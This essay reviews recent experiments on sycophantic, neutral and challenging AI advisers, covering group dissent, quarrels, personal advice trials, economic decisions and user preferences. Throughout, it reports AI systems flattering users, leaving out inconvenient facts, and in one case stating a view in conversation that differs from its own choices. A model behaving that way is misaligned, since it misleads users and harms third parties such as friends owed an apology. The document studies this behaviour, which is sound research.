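Groups have long appointed a *devil's advocate*, a member who argues against the prevailing view because somebody has asked them to. In 2024, Chiang and colleagues gave this role to a language model in groups that were making predictions about risk. Han and Martelaro report that the model could improve the groups' decisions under the right conditions. Because the researchers could check the answers, this experiment is better evidence about the quality of decisions than most later work.

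Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making*, studied groups in which disagreeing carried a risk. They divided 96 people in South Korea into 24 groups, each with three "seniors" and one "junior", and asked each group to choose a team leader and a contractor. The seniors' instructions favoured a safe option and the junior's favoured a bold one. The seniors believed they could decide whether the junior received a bonus.

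Each group made one decision without AI and one with it. In half the groups, the AI added a counterargument to the seniors' view after every eight messages, usually as a gentle question. In the other half, the junior could also send objections privately to the AI, which reworded them and posted them as its own. The seniors did not know about this channel.

The counterarguments improved the juniors' overall experience of making the decision, which they rated 4.9 out of 7, compared with 3.8 without AI. One said that the AI's dissent made them feel less alone. But the groups' decisions followed the seniors' preference about 80% of the time, and one junior saw no point in the AI if the outcome stayed the same. An organisation that installed such a system to protect dissent could make its junior staff more satisfied while still ignoring their views.

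The private channel was supposed to protect the juniors, but it made things worse. Their rating of the experience fell to 2.9, and their sense of *psychological safety* (how safe they felt expressing disagreement) fell from 4.3 without AI to 3.2. The juniors watched the group dismiss their opinions because an AI had delivered them. One senior explained, "It's an AI, so I just kind of ignored it."

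Only 12 juniors used each version of the system, so the size of these differences is uncertain. The tasks also had no correct answer, so Lee and colleagues could ask participants how satisfactory and feasible the decisions were, but could not tell whether dissent had improved the decisions. The other recent experiments on work and decisions have much the same limitation.

| What the AI did | Participants | Comparison | Evidence on quality |
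|---|---|---|---|
| Criticised its own suggestions | 24 spreadsheet users | The same tool without criticism | None |
| Raised hostile objections to a design | 45 design students | Unaided review and written guidance | Students' ratings of their own designs |
| Argued against the seniors in a group | 96 people in 24 groups | The same groups without AI | Members' ratings of their own decisions |

### Is an AI's dissent assigned or sincere?

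Research on human groups gives reason to doubt that an appointed critic can replace a sincere one. In 2001, the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and colleagues argued that assigned dissent works less well than sincere dissent. Han and Martelaro cite evidence that people struggle to argue for what they don't believe and raise weaker or more superficial objections. Lee and colleagues add that a devil's advocate cannot accurately represent opinions that other members keep to themselves, and may become unpopular for challenging powerful people.

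Some of these problems hardly apply to an AI. A language model can argue fluently for almost anything, and it has no career to lose by annoying senior people. But listeners can still discount an objection when they know the speaker would have objected anyway, and this applies to an AI at least as much as to a person.

Discounting the chatbot's objections is reasonable. A chatbot instructed to oppose the accountant will object to every plan she favours, good or bad, so she learns no more from its objection than she did from the moody friend's. If she decided to stay in her job, the same chatbot would argue that she should leave.

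We can judge whether an AI's dissent is sincere in the relevant sense without settling whether the AI believes anything. The test is whether it would give the same verdict to a user who held the opposite view. The frank friend passes this test. Song and colleagues' opposing chatbot and a sycophantic assistant both fail it, because their verdicts depend on what the user thinks. GPT-5.5 also seems to have failed it in Maier and colleagues' experiment, where it suggested much smaller donations in conversation than it chose on its own.

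By this test, most of the AI dissent in these experiments was assigned. Hruschka and Appel's chatbots opposed whatever the participant believed, Zhu and colleagues' chatbot took whichever side the participant was not arguing, and the AI in Lee and colleagues' groups argued against whatever the majority preferred. The juniors' private messages came closest to sincere dissent, since they expressed a view that a member of the group was actually defending. The seniors could not know this, and some of them ignored whatever came from the AI. None of these experiments compared a chatbot that always objects with one that objects only when its own assessment differs from the user's.

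Assigned dissent can still be useful when people can check the arguments for themselves. If a chatbot told to disagree warns the accountant about her annual bonus, its reason for doing so doesn't matter, because she can check her contract. It is harder for her to check whether employers will hold a career gap against her, so she has to rely partly on the adviser's judgment. A chatbot that would have argued the opposite to somebody else hasn't given her its judgment.

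## How do agreeable and challenging AI advisers affect choices and relationships?

Most of the experiments with challenging AI had people argue about politics, revise designs or make decisions in groups. People also ask chatbots about quarrels, money worries and career plans. An agreeable adviser might do harm there by pushing them further towards what they already wanted to do, or by making their friends and family seem less understanding by comparison. Researchers have now tested both possibilities, and their results look contradictory at first, largely because they compared agreeable AI with different things.

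### After a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues ran three experiments on conflicts between people, with 2,405 participants in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one of four posts from r/AmITheAsshole. Reddit voters had blamed the writer of each post, but GPT-4o had sided with the writer. Participants read a reply that either endorsed what they had done or said they were in the wrong. In the other experiment, participants recalled a real conflict and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot that either affirmed or disapproved of their behaviour.

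The table shows how people who received the sycophantic advice differed from those who received the critical advice. Both ratings used seven-point scales.

| Experiment | Participants | Felt "in the right" | Willing to repair the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, supposed author varied | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

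The differences were smallest for real conflicts, perhaps because participants already had firm opinions about them. Cheng and colleagues analysed participants' letters to the other person and found that 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received agreement.

The adviser's manner made no detectable difference to these judgments. In the first experiment, half of the replies were warm and human-like and half were neutral and machine-like. Participants felt about equally right and equally willing to make amends after either kind. In the second, some participants believed a person had written the reply. They trusted it more and rated it higher than those who believed an AI had written it, but it influenced both groups about equally. This fits Hruschka and Appel's finding that a blunt chatbot and a receptive one moderated people's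 political views equally.

The experiments compared a sycophantic adviser with a disapproving one, and nobody went without advice, so we cannot tell how far agreement made people stubborn and how far criticism made them conciliatory. Cheng and colleagues left out a neutral adviser because people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. In the live chats, the sycophantic chatbot endorsed users about as often as leading commercial systems do, so the experiment also suggests that people would become somewhat more willing to apologise if a default assistant started to disapprove.

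Becoming less sure of themselves would be good for people who owe an apology, but the critical chatbot may also have had this effect on some participants who were right. It disapproved regardless of who was at fault, and although Reddit voters had judged the imagined conflicts, nobody had judged the real ones.

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that did include a neutral AI. Among 1,099 people, those who had a single conversation with a sycophantic AI about a conflict blamed the other person no more, and considered that person's perspective no less, than those who talked to the neutral one. Blaming somebody else is not quite the same as feeling in the right, so both results can hold. But this one suggests that criticism accounts for much of the difference Cheng and colleagues found.

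### Three weeks of personal advice

Ibrahim and colleagues mainly studied how repeatedly returning to an agreeable adviser affects people's relationships. Their sycophantic AI actively affirmed the user's views. Their neutral AI set out several perspectives without taking sides, and the model then made a second pass to remove any validating language. All versions used GPT-4o and had the same instructions about tone, so the comparisons concern agreement rather than politeness.

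They first asked 228 people what they wanted from advice on a personal matter. People valued understanding and care (*d* = 0.77) and recognition of their strengths (*d* = 0.64) much more from someone close to them than from an AI, but valued practical information equally from both. In a second study, 391 people discussed a personal situation with one of the two AIs. The sycophantic AI scored higher than the neutral one on the qualities people had valued more from those close to them, care (*d* = 0.54) and recognition (*d* = 0.73), but no higher on information.

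A third study asked 592 people to name a friend, partner or relative they would normally consult about an issue, discuss the issue with an AI, and then predict how a conversation with that person would go. After talking to the sycophantic AI, people expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (*d* = 0.18). They also felt more strongly that they had already discussed the issue enough (*d* = 0.26). If the accountant felt that way after a pleasant chat with an AI about resigning, she might never talk to the friend who knows how much she has saved.

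In the fourth study, Ibrahim and colleagues randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI, or to no AI, and followed them for three weeks. Those with an AI had 12 conversations with it, on topics such as ending a friendship, refusing to help someone or neglecting sleep. The researchers chose situations in which the user was considering something that might be unwise, so that agreement could do some harm. The AI kept no memory of earlier conversations.

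| Outcome | Sycophantic AI compared with neutral AI |
|---|---|
| Preference for asking close friends and family over the AI | 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale (*d* = 0.19) |
| Satisfaction with real social contact | Lower, 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 (*d* = 0.20) |
| Time spent with other people | No significant difference (*d* = −0.03) |
| Feeling understood by other people | No significant difference (*d* = −0.08) |
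| Intellectual humility | No significant difference (*d* = 0.01) |
| Rating oneself above the average person | No significant difference (*d* = 0.06) |

People with the sycophantic AI became nearly as inclined to consult it as to consult the people closest to them. They were also slightly less satisfied with their social lives, although they saw other people just as much and felt no less understood by them. Ibrahim and colleagues attribute the lower satisfaction to a contrast between how well people felt understood by the AI and by other people. People in the neutral group felt 0.56 points more understood by other people than by the AI. In the sycophantic group the difference was only 0.13 points, and the smaller it was, the less satisfied people tended to be with their social contact. This explanation is plausible, but the experiment did not directly control this difference. People who were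 already disappointed in their friends might also have rated the AI as more understanding.

A drop of 0.19 points is small, and satisfaction was an exploratory measure. Of the four main outcomes the researchers named in advance, only the preference for human advisers changed significantly. The group without AI also seems to offer no comparison, because the weekly surveys measured satisfaction and that group completed only the first and last surveys. The neutral AI may therefore have made people a little more satisfied. But the trial lasted only three weeks, and the effect could grow over years of use. In Stanford University's account of the earlier experiments, Myra Cheng worries that agreeable advice will erode people's ability to handle uncomfortable situations, and this trial did not measure that ability.

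The trial is less informative about challenging AI. The planned comparisons were between the sycophantic group and the other groups, and the article does not report whether challenging and neutral AI had different effects on relationships. Compared with people who talked to the sycophantic AI, those who talked to the challenging AI felt less understood, found it less helpful, felt worse afterwards, were less certain of their views and were less inclined to act on its advice.

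Well-being over the three weeks did not differ between the sycophantic, neutral and challenging groups, and there were signs that AI users in all three groups did slightly better than people without AI. People with the challenging AI were not significantly more likely to drop out of the trial, though a $10 bonus for completing all 12 conversations gave them a reason to stay that ordinary users would not have. An analysis of the advice found that the sycophantic AI's suggestions were more self-focused and less considerate of others than those of the other two.

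### Asking for a verdict

An adviser that always takes a position may encourage people to leave their decisions to it. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues reanalysed 95,405 messages that 1,015 people had sent during the three-week trial. They counted the messages that treated the AI as an oracle, meaning those that asked it for an interpretation, a judgment, a decision or a ready-made text. "Should I resign?" would count, but "What should I consider before resigning?" would not.

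These requests made up 5.4% of messages to the sycophantic AI, 5.5% of messages to the challenging AI and 4.4% of messages to the neutral one. The average participant sent about 94 messages, so the sycophantic and challenging AIs each received roughly one more request per person over three weeks than the neutral AI did. This difference is statistically clear, but too small to suggest that people gave up their own judgment.

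The result for the challenging AI is more surprising, since people might expect an adviser that questions them to make them think for themselves. One likely reason is that both the sycophantic and the challenging AI gave more verdict-like replies than the neutral one. An AI that keeps telling the accountant what is wrong with her plan is acting as a judge, so she may start asking it for judgments. Over the three weeks, people with the challenging AI increasingly asked it to evaluate right and wrong, while those with the sycophantic AI seem to have increasingly asked it to interpret themselves and other people. However, the overall trend over time did not differ significantly between the three groups.

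People's beliefs about an adviser may matter more than its stance. In a separate experiment with 520 people, Cheng, Lam and colleagues told some participants they would discuss a decision with an AI and others that they would discuss it with a person, but everyone talked to a language model. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages to the declared AI and 11.1% of messages to the supposed person. The model had different instructions when it posed as a person, so the way it talked may explain some of this difference. Participants changed their minds by about the same amount in both groups.

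### Thirty decisions with sycophantic advice

In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) tested whether agreeable advice drives people to extremes. Each of the 1,510 participants faced ten decisions from a set of 30 that economists often study, such as how much of $3 to share with a stranger, how much to invest in a fund, or what tax a fictional person owed. In most tasks, real money depended on the choice.

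Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided without any conversation, after a short chat with an AI imitating an ordinary commercial assistant, or after a chat with an AI instructed to make them feel confident in their leaning. Each participant experienced all three conditions in different tasks. Half the chats used GPT-4o and half the newer GPT-5.2.

The ordinary AI was sycophantic by several measures. About 62% of the considerations it raised supported the user's leaning, and it was more flattering than critical in all 30 tasks. If users took this at face value, people who leaned in opposite directions should have ended up further apart. To check, Conlon and Schwardmann calculated

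change in the gap = (*U* − *D*) with AI − (*U* − *D*) without AI,

where *U* is the average choice of people who leaned towards the higher option, and *D* is the average choice of those who leaned towards the lower one. Choices are in standard deviations, so that different tasks can go into one average.

A few minutes with a sycophantic chatbot lowered *U* by 0.113 and raised *D* by 0.103. This shrank the gap between them by about 0.22, or about a fifth of the 1.03 gap without AI. The estimates pointed in this direction in 25 of the 30 tasks. The effect was similar for moral and non-moral decisions, and for decisions with and without a correct answer.

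Of 249 researchers in economics, psychology, computer science and related fields, 82.3% wrongly predicted that the AI would widen the gap. The survey they answered defined the outcome slightly differently for three of the tasks, but the gap also shrank on that definition, by 0.13. The survey also drew their attention to sycophancy before asking for predictions, which may have led them to expect a larger effect from it.

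Sycophancy still removed nearly all of the convergence. When the AI was instructed to be more supportive, 77% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's leaning, and the gap shrank by only 0.03, which could have been chance. Even so, people did not end up further apart than if they had received no advice.

Users rated the more sycophantic AI slightly lower than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment on five-point scales. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, although that difference was only marginally significant. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, people rated sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality than critical ones and were 13% more likely to say they would come back. The two results are compatible if people prefer agreement to disapproval but dislike too much agreement.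 The differences Conlon and Schwardmann found are so small, though, that many users may barely have noticed the extra agreement.

Developers do not appear to be moving towards the deliberately sycophantic version. Conlon and Schwardmann sent the same opening messages to 102 other models, and all of them raised more points for what the user was leaning towards than against it. None was as one-sided as the sycophantic version, and one-sidedness had shown no significant trend since 2024.

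Convergence does not necessarily mean better decisions. In the seven tasks with objectively correct answers, the ordinary AI modestly reduced people's errors, by 0.12 standard deviations. The other 23 tasks are harder to judge. For example, someone who can afford to lose money should invest differently from someone who cannot, so an AI that makes their choices more similar may leave one of them worse off. Participants became more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, but Cheng and colleagues' participants also felt surer after an AI endorsed behaviour that Reddit's voters had condemned.

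### How users might see through flattery

Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that people expect AI to flatter them and make allowance for it, much as a job applicant's future employer discounts a glowing reference. In a simplified version of their account, the AI has an honest estimate of the best answer but shifts it by an amount *b* towards the user's view. A user who expects a shift of *e* corrects for it, then gives what is left a weight of *w*. If two users start a distance *G* apart, with the honest estimate halfway between them, their final answers differ by

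(1 − *w*) × *G* + 2*w* × (*b* − *e*).

Suppose one accountant thinks three months of savings are enough to resign on, and another thinks nine are necessary. The AI's estimate is six months, but to please them it shifts its answer two months toward each accountant's view, telling the first four and the second eight. If both expect this shift, they work out that the AI's estimate is six. If each then gives that estimate the same weight as their own, they settle on 4.5 and 7.5 months, and the gap between them shrinks from six months to three. The same would happen if the AI shifted its answer by one month or by four, as long as both accountants knew the size of the shift.

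If they took the AI at its word, they would end up at 3.5 and 8.5 months, a little closer than before. The gap would stay at six months only if the AI shaded its estimate by three months more than they expected. On this account, ordinary assistants do little damage because people are used to them, and the more sycophantic version reduced convergence because it went beyond what they were used to.

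Some of the evidence supports this. Choices converged more among people who used AI at least weekly, who would know its habits best. Participants in Maier and colleagues' study also noticed how much GPT-5.5 sided with them. People also seem to pay some attention to the reasons they hear. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites an experiment in which people rarely adopted an AI's moral advice when it came with bad justifications.

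Other evidence suggests that people often fail to make the correction. Cheng and colleagues' participants frequently described sycophantic chatbots as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and in one experiment, the adviser's agreement had more influence on people who saw it as more objective. Batista and Griffiths' participants also became more confident in wrong rules when a default chatbot supplied the examples. These examples were number sequences, which don't look like flattery, so participants had no obvious reason to discount them. The accountant might recognise "What a brave decision!" as flattery but not notice that a chatbot had left out her annual bonus.

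Conlon and Schwardmann's analyses of the conversations are consistent with this. The share of supporting considerations predicted people's choices better than the amount of flattery did, and convergence was greater when the AI stated more checkable facts. They found no sign that supportive arguments helped people accept opposing ones. These results are only suggestive, because they are correlations within conversations that users helped to steer. Still, they give developers more reason to worry about what an assistant omits than about how much it flatters.

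### Why the results differ

The three sets of experiments do not contradict one another once their comparisons are clear.

| Experiments | Agreeable AI compared with | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Disapproving AI | People felt more in the right and less willing to repair a conflict |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | Neutral AI | People were slightly less satisfied with their social contact |
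| Conlon and Schwardmann | No AI | People's choices moved away from their initial leanings |

Conlon and Schwardmann point out that an experiment without a no-AI group cannot show whether consulting a chatbot leaves people worse off. Their own main result has the opposite limitation, because an ordinary sycophantic assistant can be better than none and still worse than one that disagrees when it should. Where the experiments overlap, both teams found that more supportive advisers left people closer to their initial positions.

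The kind of decision probably matters as well. In the economic tasks, the AI could read the whole problem and often provide useful information, such as how to work out a tax bill. In a quarrel, it has only one person's account. It may have little to offer beyond agreeing or disagreeing with that account, so a user who discounts the flattery may find no useful advice left.

People also have more reason to want a particular answer when they have behaved badly towards a friend. Conlon and Schwardmann found no difference between moral and non-moral tasks, so a moral element alone does not seem to make people easier to mislead. But they acknowledge that agreement may have stronger effects in domains closer to people's identity, and having hurt someone threatens a person's self-image much more than keeping most of $3 does.

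Ibrahim and colleagues measured a different outcome. A person could take good advice from an agreeable AI, correct perfectly for its flattery, and still come to find friends a little tiresome. The accountant's estimate of how long her savings will last resembles the economic tasks, and a sycophantic chatbot could well improve it. The question of whether her manager has treated her badly is more like the quarrels, and the chatbot has only her account.

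### Does following the advice make people happier?

*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a randomised trial with a representative sample of 2,302 people in the UK. Of those who spent 20 minutes discussing their health, career or relationships with GPT-4o, 75% later reported following its advice. According to Popular Science's *Stop asking AI for life advice*, the follow-up came two weeks after the conversation, and the share was still 60% for severe problems and high-stakes recommendations.

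*People readily follow personal advice from AI* reports that the advice had no significant long-term effect on well-being compared with casual conversation. Because the comparison group also had a conversation, the result does not rule out some benefit from talking to the AI at all. The average effect could also be close to zero because the advice helped some people and harmed others.

An agreeable adviser often recommends what someone already plans to do, and a person who then does it can truthfully report having followed the advice. The 75% figure therefore doesn't show that the AI changed what three-quarters of people did. If a chatbot endorsed the accountant's plan to resign and she did, she would count as having followed its advice, even though she would have resigned anyway.

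Well-being after two weeks may also be a poor measure of whether the advice was good. If a more critical adviser persuaded the accountant to stay until she found another job, she would still be in the unbearable office at the follow-up, perhaps less happy than if she had left. Her savings would be intact, but a survey about her mood might not show that.

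## Would people choose an adviser that challenges them?

An adviser that challenges people can't help them if they stop using it. In most of the experiments so far, researchers assigned each participant a chatbot and paid them to finish. Outside an experiment, someone whose chatbot questions her decision to resign can switch to one that praises it.

### Three advisers to choose from

In the last of their five studies, Ibrahim and colleagues asked 500 US adults to describe a personal situation they wanted advice on, then discuss it with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging AI. The AIs appeared in random order as Models A, B and C, with no description of how they differed. After three turns with each, participants picked the one they would most like to continue talking to.

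The sycophantic AI won with 54.6% of the choices, or 273 people. The numbers for the other two follow from the statistic that Ibrahim and colleagues used to test whether the choices were evenly spread. If people had chosen at random, each AI would have attracted about 166.7 of them. With *a* and *b* as the numbers who chose the other two, the reported result is

[(273 − 166.7)² + (*a* − 166.7)² + (*b* − 166.7)²] / 166.7 = 103.35.

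Since *a* and *b* add up to 227, one must be 125 and the other 102. The challenging AI was therefore the first choice of either 25% or 20% of participants. The sycophantic AI was the clear favourite, chosen by slightly more than half of participants (95% confidence interval about 50% to 59%). Neither the topic nor the order in which people tried the three AIs made a detectable difference to their choice.

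People who chose the sycophantic AI were more likely than the others to say it had understood them best, and more likely than those who chose the challenging AI to say theirs was the easiest to talk to. They were not significantly more likely to say it gave the most useful advice. Those who chose the challenging AI more often said it gave the most objective advice.

The alternatives may not have been very attractive. To make the challenging AI, the researchers inserted a hidden exchange in which the user appeared to ask the model to point out contradictions and flaws in their reasoning. None of the three was designed to show understanding first and then disagree, as the accountant's polite friend did. Hruschka and Appel's participants were far more willing to return to a chatbot that disagreed receptively than to one that disagreed bluntly, so some people who rejected the challenging AI might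 have accepted a more understanding one.

Three turns is also very little time. A warm reply is pleasant immediately, while a question about savings may not seem valuable until the rent is due. But people would not necessarily tire of agreement with longer use. In the three-week trial, people's sense of being understood grew faster with the sycophantic AI than with the neutral one. Participants had no other AI to compare theirs with, so the trial doesn't show which they would have chosen at the end.

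### Enjoying a conversation and learning from it

Hall and Hart reported a similar preference in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026) describes the experiment for Korean readers. Each of the 438 participants picked a romantic or other relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of three chatbots. One validated the participant's thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its default behaviour.

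People who talked to the validating chatbot liked it more, enjoyed the conversation more and were keener to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth, which Hall and Hart interpret as greater *cognitive engagement*, meaning more effort to reason about the problem and explain it. The default chatbot had much the same effects on liking, enjoyment and engagement as the validating one.

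Lee writes in the opening summary that people learned more from the challenging chatbot, but the experiment measured how much they felt they had learned. Someone could feel they had learned a lot from an argument and still be wrong about why their partner is angry. A test of learning would need to check the person's new opinion against something, such as the partner's own account. As Lee points out, Hall and Hart also did not measure whether anyone made a better decision, and their participants had only one conversation, on one kind of problem.

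The longer replies are ambiguous too, because they might reflect careful thought about the relationship or just a more elaborate defence of what the person already believed. A person whose view is challenged has to defend it, which takes more words than accepting a compliment. Problem drinkers also argued more when their counsellors confronted them, and the clients who resisted more went on to drink more.

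Still, how much people feel they have learned matters for what they choose. These results suggest that people enjoy validation even though they feel they learn less from it, so their preference for the validating chatbot does not seem to rest on a mistaken belief that it teaches them more. However, each participant used only one chatbot, so nobody knowingly gave up learning for enjoyment.

Hall and Hart ask in their article's title whether AI encourages lax thinking or whether "the human preference for validation" makes AI that way. According to Lee, they lean towards the second answer. Their experiment partly supports it, since people preferred validation and the default chatbot resembled the validating one, but it can't show that the preference caused the resemblance. Training on users' ratings is a plausible link, but sycophancy also rises at other stages of training.

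Users who never change a setting will mostly talk to something like the validating chatbot, and some of them make important decisions afterwards. Lee cites a survey of 1,019 people who had recently used generative AI, run by South Korea's health ministry and a government research institute. Of the 449 who had used it for mental health or counselling, 17.8% (about 80 people) said they had made a major decision, such as leaving a job or a partner, on its advice. The survey doesn't show how many had already made up their minds.

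### How much agreement people like

These results seem to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's finding that people slightly preferred an ordinary assistant to a more sycophantic one. But the ordinary assistant was already sycophantic, and Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that AI companies may have adjusted their models to the level of sycophancy users prefer.

If so, users' satisfaction rises with agreement up to about the level of a default assistant and then falls. Developers who followed satisfaction alone would have a reason to avoid extreme flattery but little reason to reduce ordinary agreement, even if the level users enjoy most is too high for their own good.

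The kind of agreement may matter as well as the amount. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) developed a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy when there is no right answer. One part of the scale, Excitement, was associated with favourable opinions of the AI, but another, Obsequiousness, was not. People may enjoy an assistant's enthusiasm for their plans but dislike its grovelling. Instructing an assistant to be more sycophantic could increase both, with little net effect on satisfaction, as in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment.

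Users don't always prefer warmth either. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) describes a pilot study of three versions of a chatbot that coaches people to exercise. The non-empathetic version had higher median ratings for enjoyment and satisfaction, while the empathetic one was rated easier to use. The empathetic chatbot expressed empathy in every message, which made its replies longer and may have made them seem less natural. Opinions varied considerably among participants, and some found all three versions friendly. A pilot study can't establish what most people want, but this one suggests that constant sympathy can become tiresome.

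Participants in *Polite But Boring?* (2026) also objected to challenging chatbots for different reasons. One reported feeling "offended and kinda upset like I was being shamed", and expected to be too upset to eat after such a reply. Others called the chatbot "snarky", "crass" or "rude". Softer wording might have satisfied these participants, but it probably would not have helped two others, who objected to the chatbot disagreeing at all. One found it "strange they were questioning my decision not to vote", and the other felt that the chatbot was not doing what it had been asked to do.

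A third group could not take the chatbot seriously. One participant compared its reply to a comedy routine, and another began to doubt its reliability because of the odd wording. If a developer makes a challenge funny so that people will tolerate it, they may ignore it.

### What happened when products changed

OpenAI's flattering update to GPT-4o in April 2025 accidentally tested how much agreement people would accept. Users who tried it early had seemed to like it, but many others complained after the release, and OpenAI withdrew it. According to Lee's summary of OpenAI's explanation, a new reward based on users' clicks had weakened an older reward that limited sycophancy. The assistant's memory of earlier conversations may also have made the flattery worse.

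This suggests that a good first impression is a poor guide to what people will think after a few days. It is weaker evidence about what most users wanted, because the people who complained may not have been typical. Many others may have enjoyed the flattery or not noticed it.

In August 2025, OpenAI made a change in the other direction when it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT. Many users protested that the new model was colder, and within days OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers. Some protesters were attached to the old model's warmth, while others objected to losing, without warning, a tool they had built their work around. This protest is compatible with the earlier one if users dislike conspicuous flattery but value an assistant that seems to know and like them, or if different users took part in each.

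Companies have given users some choice in how an assistant talks to them. When OpenAI released GPT-5, it also introduced preset personalities for ChatGPT, including the sarcastic Cynic and the supportive Listener. Earlier in 2025, it had released Monday, a version of ChatGPT with a weary, sarcastic manner. Reviewers of Friend, a pendant that listens to its wearer and sends comments to their phone, complained that it was condescending.

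A company can offer a sarcastic option without many people using it, and those who try it may want jokes more than criticism. Sarcasm is also a matter of tone, and an assistant can be sarcastic without disagreeing. A cynical assistant could mock the accountant's office and her manager, then help her resign on Friday without mentioning her savings. A setting that changed how readily the assistant disagreed would be a much better test of whether people want to be challenged.

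Ibrahim and colleagues doubt that such settings would be enough. They argue that developers will have to make most of the changes in the models themselves, because most participants chose the sycophantic AI over the alternatives and real users often push assistants to validate them. The argument is partly convincing, particularly because the people who most need a challenge may be the least likely to switch it on. But the participants chose between unlabelled systems, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest testing whether people would choose differently if they knew each system's style or had read a warning about its effects.

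Settings could also help people for whom a single default works badly. If a developer gave everyone the most popular of the three AIs, 227 of the 500 participants would get one they had not chosen.

### What people would want on reflection

A choice made after a few minutes of conversation shows what people enjoyed. It is weaker evidence of what they would want if they knew how each adviser would affect them and had time to think about it. The accountant might prefer the admiring chatbot on a bad evening and later wish it had asked about her savings.

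Many users don't know enough to make an informed choice. Stanford University reports that participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments described the sycophantic AI as objective as often as they did the critical one. Dan Jurafsky, the senior author, said users know that models flatter them, but don't know that the flattery makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

People may recognise agreement more easily when they can compare it with a reply that doesn't agree. Each of Cheng and colleagues' participants received advice from only one kind of AI, whereas Ibrahim and colleagues' participants tried three, and those who chose the challenging AI were more likely to cite its objectivity. This reading is tentative because people gave their reasons after choosing and may have been justifying a decision made on other grounds.

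What people say they want from an AI also differs from why they choose one. In Ibrahim and colleagues' first study, people valued understanding and care much less from an AI than from someone close to them. In their last study, feeling understood was one of the main reasons people gave for choosing the sycophantic AI. The two studies had different participants and asked different questions, so they don't prove that anyone acted against their considered wishes. People may have found that they liked feeling understood by an AI once they tried it.

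That possibility is one reason to respect the choice. People often learn what they want by trying things, and their earlier opinion is not necessarily wiser than the one they form afterwards. Comfort also has value in itself. Lee notes that not every conversation is for learning, and that a chatbot can be both accurate and cruel if it starts by contradicting someone after a hard day.

The user may also know things that the assistant doesn't. If three friends have already warned the accountant about her savings and she has decided to resign anyway, a fourth warning may be useless, and she might need help with the letter instead. A developer that overrides such choices because it expects users to thank it later is relying on a guess that is hard to check, and it could use the same reasoning to justify almost any design it preferred.

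The known harms are also modest. After three weeks, people who used the sycophantic AI were only slightly less satisfied with their social contact than people who used the neutral one. An adult who accepts that harm to have a more pleasant adviser is not obviously making a mistake.

Ibrahim and colleagues point out that small effects on individuals can still add up when hundreds of millions of people use an assistant. They also found no sign that the effects were concentrated among people with few social ties, more agreeable personalities or greater trust in AI, so a developer can't easily protect a vulnerable minority and leave everyone else to choose.

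Sycophantic advice can also harm people who had no say in choosing the adviser. If it makes someone less willing to apologise after a quarrel, the friend who deserved an apology may not get one. The user's preference is a reason to keep the conversation pleasant, but it isn't a good reason to give the friend's side of the story less weight.

The case for respecting the user's preference is stronger when a decision mainly affects the user, as the accountant's resignation does. But Ibrahim and colleagues' participants chose the sycophantic AI because it understood them and was easy to talk to. They did not ask it to leave out inconvenient facts, and nobody told them that it might. Similarly, if the accountant picks the chatbot that understands her best, she has not agreed to let it leave out her bonus.

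## How could an AI assistant offer useful friction without being harsh or erratic?

An assistant can be as warm as its users like and still add friction through what it says. The experiments so far give little reason to make its tone colder. The five main ways to add friction are to state the strongest objection to a plan, ask a question before answering, pause before a step with serious consequences, show several independent views, and act as a critic when the user asks for one.

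### Objections and questions

To find the strongest objection to a plan, a model has to assess the plan separately from what the user hopes to hear. The wording of a request can make this harder, as in an example from *Toward Reasonable Parrots* by Musi, Kokciyan and colleagues (2025). Posing as a child, they asked ChatGPT how to convince their parents that they needed a new smartphone. It suggested tactics, such as finding the right moment, and offered to write a speech. When they asked instead whether a child should buy a new iPhone, it listed considerations such as the child's maturity and the family's finances.

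This was a single pair of answers, and someone who asks for help with persuasion can expect tactics. But the accountant makes the same kind of request when she asks for help with a resignation letter. A developer could have the model first consider, in reasoning she doesn't see, whether a stranger in her position should resign. The model could then help with the letter and mention the strongest reason not to resign. One objection will often work better than six, because she may skim a long list and miss the point about her savings.

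The assistant must also be free not to object. If its instructions required it to object, she would learn nothing about her plan from the objection, as with the chatbots that opposed everybody, and she might give up a good idea because of it.

Often the assistant lacks a fact it needs to judge a plan, such as how much the accountant has saved, and can ask for it. *Better Slow than Sorry* (İnan, Sicilia and colleagues, 2025) studies questions as one of five types of "positive friction", meaning deliberately slowing a conversation for a long-term benefit. The other four are stating an assumption, giving details nobody requested, repeating an earlier statement, and pausing to reflect or change course.

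They tested three of the types on two tasks, with GPT-4o-mini playing the user. In one task, a model made travel and restaurant bookings. In the other, it did household chores in a text-based simulation.

| Friction added | Conversations that met all the user's requirements | Chores completed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.4% | 51.5% |
| Stating assumptions | 59.0% | 52.2% |
| Asking questions | 59.9% | 59.0% |
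| Giving extra details | 61.9% | 52.9% |
| All three | 62.8% | 46.1% |

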